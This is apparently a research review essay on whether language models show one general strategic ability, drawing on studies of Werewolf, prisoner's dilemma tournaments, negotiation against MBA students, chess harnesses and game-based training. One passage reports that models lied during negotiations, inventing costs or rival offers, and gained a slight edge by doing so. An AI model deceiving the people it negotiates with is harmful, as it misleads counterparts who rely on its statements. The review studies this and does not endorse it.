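Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate in each role. They then rated the models using a hypothetical contest in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the role that best separates the two models. A model's rating is its average advantage in the resulting matchups. The ratings range from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini.

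Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash made positive contributions in every role, while GPT-5 mini did badly in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative scores as Seer, which the researchers interpreted as difficulty sharing private information without arousing suspicion. In a separate analysis, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team in every role, but the value of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and which model it replaced.

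A weakness as Seer doesn't by itself show that persuading people of the truth and deceiving them are separate skills, because Seer may simply be the harder role. To show a double dissociation, the study would also need a model that does well as Seer and badly as werewolf, and the researchers name none. The eight models also fall into one consistent order, with no cycles of wins, so one number summarises play at Werewolf quite well despite its mixture of roles.

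The votes also don't show who persuaded whom. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried measuring how often each model voted for an actual opponent, which was about 65% of the time for every model, and how often the vote succeeded, which was nearly always. The models tend to agree on a target during the discussion, and a player who has worked out the truth may vote with the group to hide what it knows. Asking each player privately whom it suspects, before and after every speech, would measure persuasion much better.

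### Reasoning depth in 13 games

Jia and colleagues tried to measure how many steps ahead models reason about other players. They gave 22 models 13 short games, 30 times each, and fitted a model of human behaviour to the choices. It resembles the level-k model, except that each level responds to a mix of all the levels below it, and a player's level k varies from one choice to the next according to this formula:

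f_k = τ^k · e^(−τ) / k!

Here f_k is the probability of playing at level k, and τ is the average level, which the researchers call reasoning depth. A second number, the precision, allows for mistakes by making players choose the better option usually instead of always. The researchers then look for the values that make the observed choices most likely. These are the depths of three leading models in the basic version of three types of game:

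| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

o1 and DeepSeek-R1 form a textbook double dissociation. o1 appears to reason deeply in competition and hardly at all when interests are mixed, and DeepSeek-R1 does the opposite. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and 30 choices are few, but the difference is too large for chance.

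A depth of 0.14 is harder to interpret. The researchers' example of a mixed-motive game is a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs described above, in which defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Apart from mistakes, every level above 0 therefore defects, while level 0 chooses at random and defects half the time. At depth τ, the share of defections is then 1 − e^(−τ)/2. A depth of 0.14 corresponds to 17 defections in 30, and DeepSeek-R1's 2.72 to about 29.

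So in this game, the measure of depth is little more than a count of defections. A model that reasoned carefully and decided to cooperate every time would get a depth of zero, the same as a model that chose at random. The competitive example has a solution in which the first player mixes all three options, in proportions of about 37%, 49% and 13%, so a player who varies its choices for good reasons can look partly random. The contrast between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may therefore reflect what each model tends to do as much as how far ahead it thinks.

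### Skill and disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating, avoiding risk or refusing to lie. It affects scores without being a skill. A model that refuses to deceive will play the werewolf role badly even if it could invent a convincing lie, but its scores as Seer, a role that rewards telling the truth, would suffer much less.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models have recognisable dispositions. In their tournaments, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another and against ten classic programs. The more successful players became more numerous after each phase. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, Google's Gemini went back to cooperating in only about 3% of cases after an opponent exploited it, compared with 16–47% for OpenAI's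 models, depending on the tournament, and about 63% for Anthropic's Claude.

One tournament shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's play reflects its disposition or a lack of skill. After every round, a match had a 75% chance of ending and a 25% chance of continuing. Against tit for tat, cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/0.75 = 4 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 0.25/0.75 ≈ 5.33. Cooperating would score at least as well only if the chance of another round were at least 50%. Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time. OpenAI's model cooperated almost always, and the selection process eliminated it.

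The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, and by that standard OpenAI's model played badly. It may have been unable to work out that defecting would score more. But its choice rarely changed even when it mentioned in its written reasoning how soon the match might end, so a fixed habit of cooperating seems more likely. The study used small models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the particular styles it found may not apply to current models.

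A tendency to defect can be mistaken for strategic skill. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 scored well in games like the prisoner's dilemma mostly because it defected, especially after its partner had defected once. GPT-4 would have ranked near the top on those games, but might not have on games that reward rebuilding trust.

Very different styles can also succeed in poker. In the September Game Arena study, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 12% of the time. Both finished well in profit. In the matches between Opus 5 and Sol, Opus 5 bet or raised in 50% of its actions and Sol in 29%. Sol won, but its style may simply have suited that opponent.

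Researchers can reduce the effect of disposition by stating the goal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told models to play their strongest move at chess and to maximise expected winnings at poker, because a model might otherwise reasonably protect its chips or play to entertain. This remedy is not reliable. Za, Panos and Čuhel (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions.

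Another check is to change something that should not matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same amount, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, and tests whether models cooperate more or less. If a model's choices shift, it is responding to the size of the stakes, and its score in any one version of the game partly reflects that sensitivity.

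Dispositions are also fairly stable across situations. After seeing a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for 51% of the variation in its behaviour in other scenarios, on average. If several games reward ruthlessness, ruthless models will do well in all of them, and an analyst may mistake the resulting correlation for evidence of a strategic trait. If one game rewards ruthlessness and another generosity, the same dispositions will make two related skills look separate.

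### Separate traits or uneven expressions of one

If calculation and opponent modelling were separate traits, models would differ in which kinds of game suited them. Shadarevian and colleagues looked for such differences by estimating how the strength of each of their 12 models changed with each of five measures of complexity. Of the 60 slopes, 11 clearly differed from zero. Six of those involved temporal contingency, and a single ability could explain that pattern, as described earlier.

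Games that depend more on the opponent's strategy were hardly better or worse at separating strong models from weak ones. The models may differ little in opponent modelling, but players could learn almost nothing about an opponent from a single deal, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Game Arena's 100-hand poker matches are better suited to the question. Its rankings use total winnings, which don't show which models adapt, but comparing each model's winnings in the first and last hands of a match would.

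The positive correlations among all ten Game Arena games are easier to explain with a shared ability than with three unrelated ones. But a shared ability alone can't explain why Opus 5 beats Sol at checkers and loses to it at chess. The best description so far is one broad ability plus sizeable differences between models, some of which come from effort, format and disposition. Those differences don't correspond well to calculation, opponent modelling and persuasion. Persuasion is the least certain of the three, because no game score, including Werewolf's, measures whether a model changed someone's mind.

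## Models that negotiate well and play board games badly

In 2025 and early 2026, researchers found that a language model could match or beat trained business-school students at negotiation, while many models could not reliably beat a chess player that moved at random. This seems to count against even a single broad ability, because if both tasks drew mainly on one ability, a model that negotiates well should also beat a random chess player. But the two findings come from separate studies of mostly different models, and the studies penalised mistakes very differently.

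### Negotiation against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases adapted from an MBA negotiation course. Two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each side privately knows what every possible deal is worth to it and what it will get if the talks fail. The "pie" is the total that the two sides gain from a deal compared with walking away, and a negotiator's score is its share of the pie.

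In a case about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the pie over 68 negotiations with the students. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of this gap may come from the role. Some roles are easier than others, which is why the researchers' ranking of models corrects for them.

In the second case, the students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several terms, in roles the researchers assigned at random. The researchers had just coached the students on this kind of bargaining and had given GPT-5 extra software to track the talks and plan each round. The students took 53.8% of the pie over 40 negotiations, a lead that could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

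Another test measured how much value two negotiators create together. Pairs of students created 87.4% of the maximum possible value. Only a few leading models did better without extra software. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and pairs of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students. Several models did worse, including GPT-4.1 (80.5%), Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%).

General capability seems to explain part of these differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using LMArena ratings to measure capability. The models divided items, bargained over treaties and decided together which projects to fund. More capable models created more joint value and also took more from weaker opponents.

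The size of the effect depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was the least sensitive to gaps in capability. But in the thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), the signs of exploitation were strongest in diplomatic bargaining and the division of items. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that the identity of a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain at the other's expense than the model's capability rank.

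### Chess against a random opponent

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it could not see the earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went ten exchanges without moving.

Only reasoning models scored above 50%, counting a draw as half a win. The 15 reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the other 29 models won 0.7%. Another 35 models, many of them small or old, never finished a game.

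The random player checkmated the non-reasoning models in only 2.8% of games and never checkmated the reasoning models. Non-reasoning models lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, and reasoning models lost 24% that way. Most of the errors were replies that the software could not read as any of the three actions, and the other 38% were illegal moves.

The researchers then matched the best models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating, 758 on the scale used by the website chess.com, where the average player is rated 611.

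This figure probably understates how well o3 played. A player of that strength should score about 94% against an opponent rated 250 and a little under half against one rated 750. o3 scored 82% and 72%, which suggests it lost some games for reasons unrelated to the opponent's strength. One likely reason is that the researchers counted a game as lost if the model took too long to respond.

Ratings against the chess engine correlated at 0.686 with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming (p = 0.089). That p-value implies only seven data points, and the engine tests covered only four models at different reasoning settings. The 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.14 to 0.95, which is too wide to show whether chess and coding skill are correlated.

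### Applying the rules of a game

A model might fail at a game because it cannot apply the rules, even if it is good at choosing among legal moves. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested this without asking models to play well. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and checked the answers against an exact simulator. These are the percentages of answers that were completely right:

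| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List every legal move | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

Even a low error rate becomes a problem over several moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% chance of getting each move right, it would get five in a row right 80% of the time. Its actual figure was 73%, and a game of chess lasts far longer than five moves.

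Chess was among the hardest games for listing legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list for 15% of chess positions, and the other three models never did. The models also tended to replace the written rules with more familiar ones. In a game that allows movement in only four directions, they sometimes proposed diagonal moves. When the rules of another game left out an obvious restriction, the models applied it anyway.

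Weaker models make illegal moves even in simple games. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested six models on positions from Ludo, a dice game in which players race their pieces around a board. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while Qwen-2.5-7B made them about 40% of the time. A model with that error rate would forfeit most games before its strategy mattered.

### Mistakes cost more in chess

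A clumsy message in a negotiation may reduce a model's share by a few points, while three unreadable replies in *LLM Chess* forfeit the whole game. A model that makes small errors at the same rate in both tasks would therefore look much worse at chess.

The way each study screened models widened this difference. Zhu and colleagues started from 326 models and kept only those that could walk away when no deal was possible and could complete a negotiation with several terms. Kolasani and colleagues kept models that broke the instructions, because they were also measuring instruction-following.

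Errors that remained after screening also did limited harm in negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its final terms in the required format only 62% of the time, and it often broke the format by adding an explanation. Yet more than 84% of its negotiations ended in a deal, so the format errors apparently did not void most of them. Grok 3 got its arithmetic right only 15% of the time but still ranked in the middle of the table.

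High negotiation scores are easy to reach if the scoring ignores time. Liang and Xu's models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, while an ideal negotiator would take 1.25. When the scoring accounted for delay, the models lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

### Harness, board and training data

The harness accounts for much of the poor chess. Kolasani and colleagues changed it for two reasoning models at their low settings, playing 30 games against the random opponent each time:

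| Version of the harness | o4-mini score (%) | Grok 3 Mini score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board and legal moves supplied, so the model only has to move | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Board in standard one-line chess notation | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| The same notation without access to legal moves | 86.7 | 36.7 |

o4-mini won nearly every game once it no longer had to request information. Grok 3 Mini's gain of 10 points could be luck, but its drop without access to legal moves is too large for that. Each model was therefore sensitive to a different part of the harness, and a single version of it could easily put two equally good players in the wrong order.

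In another test, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed moves, and another model that follows instructions well chose the final reply. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 32% to 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 42% to 79% in the same arrangement. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 30% by itself, so the reasoning models had probably been generating good moves but failing to submit them in the right form.

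Difficulty keeping track of the board is a weaker explanation for the poor play in *LLM Chess*, because a model could ask for the current position on every turn. The model may still have misread the board or lost track while looking ahead. Showing o4-mini the earlier moves cut its blunders from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%, though its score barely changed.

Keeping track of the position matters more in long games. In the September Game Arena study, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that errors clustered late in chess games, when weaker models also made many more illegal moves.

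A model can also play badly when it has a complete description of the board. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a strong chess network and trained it to read the network's internal representation of the board. An early version reached a rating of 1782. Another version, given the same training but a complete written list of the pieces and their squares instead, lost all 32 of its games. This small model needed a better way to analyse the position as well as a correct description of it, though a much larger model might need less help.

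Training data explains some of the illegal moves. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, GPT models made more illegal moves in positions that were less similar to those in their training data. In the least familiar positions, at least 70% of their moves were illegal.

But familiarity is not essential for applying rules. Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their games' rules with random strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over five moves fell from 73% to 64%, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 39% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did even worse, at 52%, when the researchers used unrelated ordinary words instead. Gemini, the stronger model, could mostly work from the logic of the rules, while GPT-OSS relied heavily on familiar names.

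Training data may help models more with negotiation than with chess, because the data include huge amounts of ordinary conversation and almost any sensible sentence is allowed in a negotiation. Chess leaves much less room for approximate answers.

### Weaknesses that the other side does not punish

A negotiator can get a good share of the value without good strategy if the other side bargains badly too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over a car, with ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers told one side which terms mattered most to the other.

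A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about delivery should offer faster delivery in return for a higher price. The informed models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but often gave way on them without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had this information, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither side had it.

The final terms depended much more on the first price either side named than on what the terms were worth to each side. Requiring the models to ask for something in return for each concession did not make the deals more efficient. A skilled opponent could exploit these habits, but another copy of the model has them too. The experiments used Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may do better.

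Part of the apparent gap between negotiation and chess also comes from using a much tougher human standard for chess. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5 with students who had taken a semester-long course, whereas people usually compare chess programs with masters who have played for many years. Someone who took up chess a semester ago would probably lose to many of today's models.

### Evidence for separate skills

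Some differences between the two tasks do not look like effects of scoring or software. Zhang and colleagues found that more time to reason did not reliably improve models' bargaining, while longer reasoning raised scores in *LLM Chess*. This suggests that performance depends more on careful calculation in chess than in negotiation. But the extra reasoning could also have found better offers that the opponents refused.

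Negotiators can also gain from claims that the other side cannot check. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge when negotiators lied. The lie rate of o4-mini was 6% in cases with several terms and 47% in haggling over a single price, where a seller can invent costs or rival offers. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the value, but the difference between never lying and always lying was only about 3 percentage points. Chess has no equivalent of this skill, but the advantage is too small to explain why some models negotiate so much better than others.

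### The same models on both sides

No single model in the original contrast negotiated well and played chess badly. GPT-5, which negotiated against the students, was not in *LLM Chess*. Three models were in both studies, and none of them was among the best negotiators. GPT-4.1 scored 44% against the random chess player, and when it negotiated with a copy of itself, the two created less value than pairs of students. Grok 3 Mini scored 86% at its high reasoning setting but ranked 11th of 13 in competitive bargaining over several terms. o4-mini scored 96% at its high setting and ranked eighth in price bargaining.

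Newer models allow a better comparison, because six of the PieArena models also played chess in the September Game Arena study. For five of them, Zhu and colleagues reported how much value two copies of the same model created when they negotiated with each other. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 clearly beat the students. GPT-5.2 reached 92.4% of the largest possible pie, Grok 4.1 Fast 84.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 80.0%. In chess, the order was Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5. The two orders are nearly the same, although five models are too few to establish a correlation.

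When models bargained against one another over several terms, Zhu and colleagues counted Claude Opus 4.5 among the leaders, although it ranked eighth of ten at chess. That gap between negotiation and chess is real, but much smaller than it would be for a skilled negotiator that could not beat an opponent moving at random.

### Chess in late 2026

The claim that language models play chess badly is now out of date. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had three models play 32 games each against eight chess engines of known strength, all at a high reasoning setting. The ratings use the scale of the website Lichess:

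| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Median FIDE Master, a title below grandmaster | 2470 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

With so few games, each model's rating could be off by about 180 points either way, so it is unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. Both are still far stronger than the average online player. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only seventh at chess in Game Arena's November table, so the best models are probably stronger than these ratings show.

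The rise from 758 to 2201 exaggerates the progress, because Lichess ratings tend to be higher than chess.com ratings and the two studies used different harnesses. Game Arena results also cast doubt on the lower figure. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 316 points above o3 there, which would put it at about 1070 if o3's true rating were 758. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would then have gained over 1,100 points in one release. More likely, the *LLM Chess* harness and the low reasoning setting lowered o3's rating.

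Today's models still make calculation errors that a master would usually avoid. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a serious mistake on its first move 87% of the time. When it also had to predict how play would continue, it avoided serious mistakes throughout the line only 62% of the time.

The most useful evidence on the remaining gap is Game Arena's November study, where chess and bargaining rankings correlated at 0.62 even though Google's and xAI's models had opposite strengths. Language models can therefore be noticeably better at one than the other, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that they negotiate like trained people and cannot play a board game.

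## What training a model to reason improves, and in which games

To test claim 5, that improving one strategic skill improves the others, researchers must change one thing about a model and measure what else changes. Some have let the same model reason for longer, and others have trained a model on one game and tested it on different ones.

If longer reasoning helped at every game, the cause could be a common strategic ability, or extra time could help with almost any task. If training on poker did not improve bargaining, the training might have taught facts about poker without improving whatever the two games share. Because neither kind of result is decisive by itself, the most informative experiments include a control, such as the same amount of training on mathematics.

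### Training and thinking budgets

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers then set it problems whose answers a program can check, and it writes out its working before it answers. In the method that Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, build on, the model attempts each problem several times, and every attempt gets a score called an advantage:

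advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model attempts a problem four times and is right once, its rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempt slightly more likely and that of the others slightly less likely. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result become more common because successful attempts tend to contain them.

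Games make this harder because the reward may arrive only after many turns. Training then penalizes a good move in a lost game as much as the mistake that lost it. Yuan and colleagues assign credit turn by turn. They also compare each attempt only with others played from the same seat, since moving first is often an advantage.

A thinking budget limits how much a trained model can write before it answers. Raising the budget doesn't change what the model has learned, so comparing two budgets for the same model isolates the effect of longer reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model mixes the effect of training with every other difference between them.

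Even then, the gain can depend on the harness. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol play the survival game Craftax at several reasoning settings. As reasoning increased, its score levelled off near 11% of the maximum with a basic harness, but kept rising, to 15.8%, with one that supplied guidance and kept a memory of plans and landmarks. Each figure averages only five games. At a fixed reasoning setting, switching the harness's display of the game from its original text to a grid of symbols raised Sol's score from 0.3% to 11.4%, a much bigger gain than any from extra reasoning.

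### Negotiation with and without reasoning

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had models play three negotiation games in English, German and Italian, with two copies of the same model on the two sides. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide items that each values differently, and both get nothing if their final proposals conflict. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep under a weight limit, which is largely a packing problem. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine rule-following with the quality of the result. These are the scores without and with reasoning, averaged over the three languages:

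| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 → 84 | 71 → 96 | 83 → 98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 → 79 | 74 → 96 | 85 → 97 |
| Claude 4 | 78 → 86 | 83 → 90 | 27 → 83 |
| Qwen3 80B | 18 → 59 | 32 → 86 | 7 → 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 → 21 | 28 → 5 | 42 → 19 |

GPT-5 gained 31.4 points on average with reasoning, at almost four times the cost. The comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude are between two modes of one model, while Qwen3 has separately trained versions for the two modes. The reasoning version of Llama, which learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the original in all three games, so training that adds reasoning does not always help.

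The raw gains show no consistent advantage for calculation. GPT-5 gained most in Deal or No Deal and least in the packing game, and Claude did the opposite. But GPT-5 scored 83 in the packing game without reasoning, so it gained 15 of a possible 17 points there. As a share of the points still available, gains were smallest in Deal or No Deal for all four models that improved. They ranged from 37% to 78% there, compared with 77% to 87% in Air Balloon Survival.

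This fits the idea that reasoning helps calculation more than bargaining, but the games are a poor test of bargaining against a rival. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, the players' goal was to maximise their joint score. In the other half, the score measured whether one side could still have gained without the other losing anything, so a player who gave nearly everything away could score well. Some of the improvement may also come from fewer conflicting proposals. In Air Balloon Survival, some prompts included an instruction to write out strategic reasoning even when the reasoning mode was off, which probably raised the baseline scores.

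Other comparisons weakly support the same conclusion. Longer reasoning raised scores in *LLM Chess*, clearly helped only one of four models in *GENSTRAT*, and did not reliably improve bargaining in Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Judging games before playing them

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge 121 two-player grid games, mostly unpublished variants of tic-tac-toe, without playing them. One question was what result to expect, which takes calculation. For the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, they measured each model's accuracy by R², which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely the model's predictions track those estimates.

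Three models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.19 to 0.30, GPT-4's from 0.31 to 0.38 and DeepSeek V3's from 0.35 to 0.40. Simulating random moves and averaging the results scored 0.39, so writing out reasoning brought these models at most to about that level. Human novices scored 0.62. The reasoning models ranged from 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.82 for GPT-5.

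GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its training to reason. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is DeepSeek V3 and R1, which share a base model. R1 scored only 0.03 higher than V3 with written-out reasoning, and the margins of error overlap.

From GPT-4 to o3, the estimates of OpenAI's models came closer both to perfect play and to the judgments of human novices. GPT-5's estimates came closer still to perfect play but matched the novices' judgments less well, and it was hard to make GPT-5 imitate a novice through instructions. This matters for opponent modelling, because a player who assumes perfect opponents will mispredict real ones. On how much fun each game would be, reasoning models were generally closer to people than other models, but the more advanced reasoning models were not consistently closer than the rest.

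### Learning one card game and playing another

Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained models on hundreds of thousands of moves by strong players, mostly computer programs, at eight card and tile games. They then tested a model trained on one game at the other seven. These results are for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Game tested | Before training | After training on another game (best of seven) | After training on the game itself |
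|---|---|---|---|
| Dou dizhu (win rate) | 0.09 | 0.29 (Guandan) | 0.81 |
| Guandan (round win rate) | 0.00 | 0.02 (limit hold'em) | 0.64 |
| Limit hold'em (reward) | 1.05 | 2.56 (Leduc hold'em) | 2.84 |
| Japanese mahjong (reward, 0 to 3) | 0.04 | 0.13 (Guandan) | 1.44 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one game helps more with another when their rules are similar. Training on Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, gave most of the benefit of training on full limit hold'em. Training on Guandan, which plays much like dou dizhu, more than tripled the model's win rate at dou dizhu. But after training on dou dizhu, the model could not win at Guandan, which is more complex.

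The poker transfer may involve little strategic skill, because the opponent in those tests chose its actions at random. A model that bets often will beat such an opponent at any form of poker. The Qwen models trained on the five non-poker games all scored exactly 0.637 at Leduc hold'em, and the untrained model scored 0.63, which hints that they were all following a similar fixed pattern.

Training on all eight games together improved dou dizhu in all three model families. Mahjong, gin rummy and limit hold'em got worse in every family, Leduc hold'em did not change, and Uno and no-limit hold'em improved in some families. But the researchers report lower results on every game except dou dizhu and Guandan, and interpret this as a conflict between games. The mixture also contained fewer examples of each game, with gin rummy falling from 400,000 to 50,000, so less practice could explain some of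 the decline.

Models trained on the mixture also became noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics and coding, although further training on general material restored part of the loss. The training examples contained moves but no reasoning, so the models learned what strong players do but not how to work it out. The training might transfer more widely if models had to reason their way to each move.

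### Self-play

In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself, writes out its reasoning, and learns from wins and losses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (the three-card game) and a simple negotiation game. They trained separate copies on one game each, which comes close to a direct test of claim 5. These are the win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

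| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained on negotiation | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Trained on all three | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no game training | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

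Each copy gained an average of 30 percentage points at the game it trained on and 8 points at the other two. The 8-point gain may not reflect a common ability, because learning to follow rules and give readable answers could produce a gain of that size. The starting model played tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker worse than random moves would. Training on a different game raised it only to about the random level at tic-tac-toe and left it below that level at Kuhn poker.

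The gains in negotiation are harder to dismiss, because the copies trained on tic-tac-toe and poker won about 30% of their games, far more than random moves. Yet the instruction-tuned model, which was trained to follow instructions in general but not to play these games, won 46%. It even beat the copy trained on negotiation, so better instruction-following could explain the improvement.

A weak opponent can hide differences between models when they are tested on games they weren't trained on. In Pig Dice, a dice game about when to stop rolling, all the trained copies beat Gemini in at least 97% of games, up from 0.2% before training. But when the copies played one another, the one trained on poker won 91.7% of the time and the one trained on negotiation won 1.1%.

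### From games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues also found that training on the three games raised the base model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them mathematical, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Practice with the format does not fully explain this gain. Training the model on 25,000 recorded games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%, and training it against fixed opponents instead of an improving copy of itself also gave smaller gains.

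The gain was smaller when Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the same code on the same base model in *Stratagem*. It averaged about 4.4 points across the eight benchmarks, and half of that came from Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems. Scores were unchanged on one competition and fell on another. These competitions have few questions, so one or two answers can move a score by several points.

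A model that already reasons gains much less from the same training, which added only 1.4 points to a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also report that an unadjusted version of their method made the model stop writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores then fell. Game training most likely works by teaching a base model to reason at length before answering, which helps with almost any problem.

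Feng and colleagues' results on single games support this reading. They added a reward for reasoning that another model judged to be abstract and well developed. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 8.0 points, training on Kuhn poker alone by 9.0 and training on negotiation alone by 7.7. If each game had taught a distinct strategic skill, we would expect the gains from a board game and a negotiation to differ more.

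Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran the comparison with the most useful controls. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B in the same way on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, then tested them on 3,100 reasoning puzzles:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games produced the largest gain on these puzzles, but training on mathematics produced 84% as much. The 1.2-point difference is statistically clear (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), although the interval does not include variation between repeated training runs. Results on harder mathematics and real coding tasks were inconclusive. All 100 games were single-player, so the results are not evidence about opponent modelling or persuasion.

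### Competitive and cooperative games

Yuan and colleagues started with a model that could already reason, which removes part of the problem with base models. They trained it on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The model trained on all three games scored 54.3% at small Hanabi, while a copy trained only on the two competitive games scored 24.5%. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that cooperative skill needs cooperative training.

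Another of their results conflicts with that conclusion. Copies trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on Kuhn poker scored 50.5% and 45.0% at small Hanabi, not far below the 55.6% of the copy trained on Hanabi itself. Training on both competitive games should not do so much worse than training on either one alone, so chance differences between training runs may be larger than the effect under study.

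Response length also affects scores. When the researchers removed a penalty for long answers, the copy trained on tic-tac-toe fell from 50.5% to 38.2% at small Hanabi. The share of games lost because an answer ran too long rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, so the drop had little to do with cooperation.

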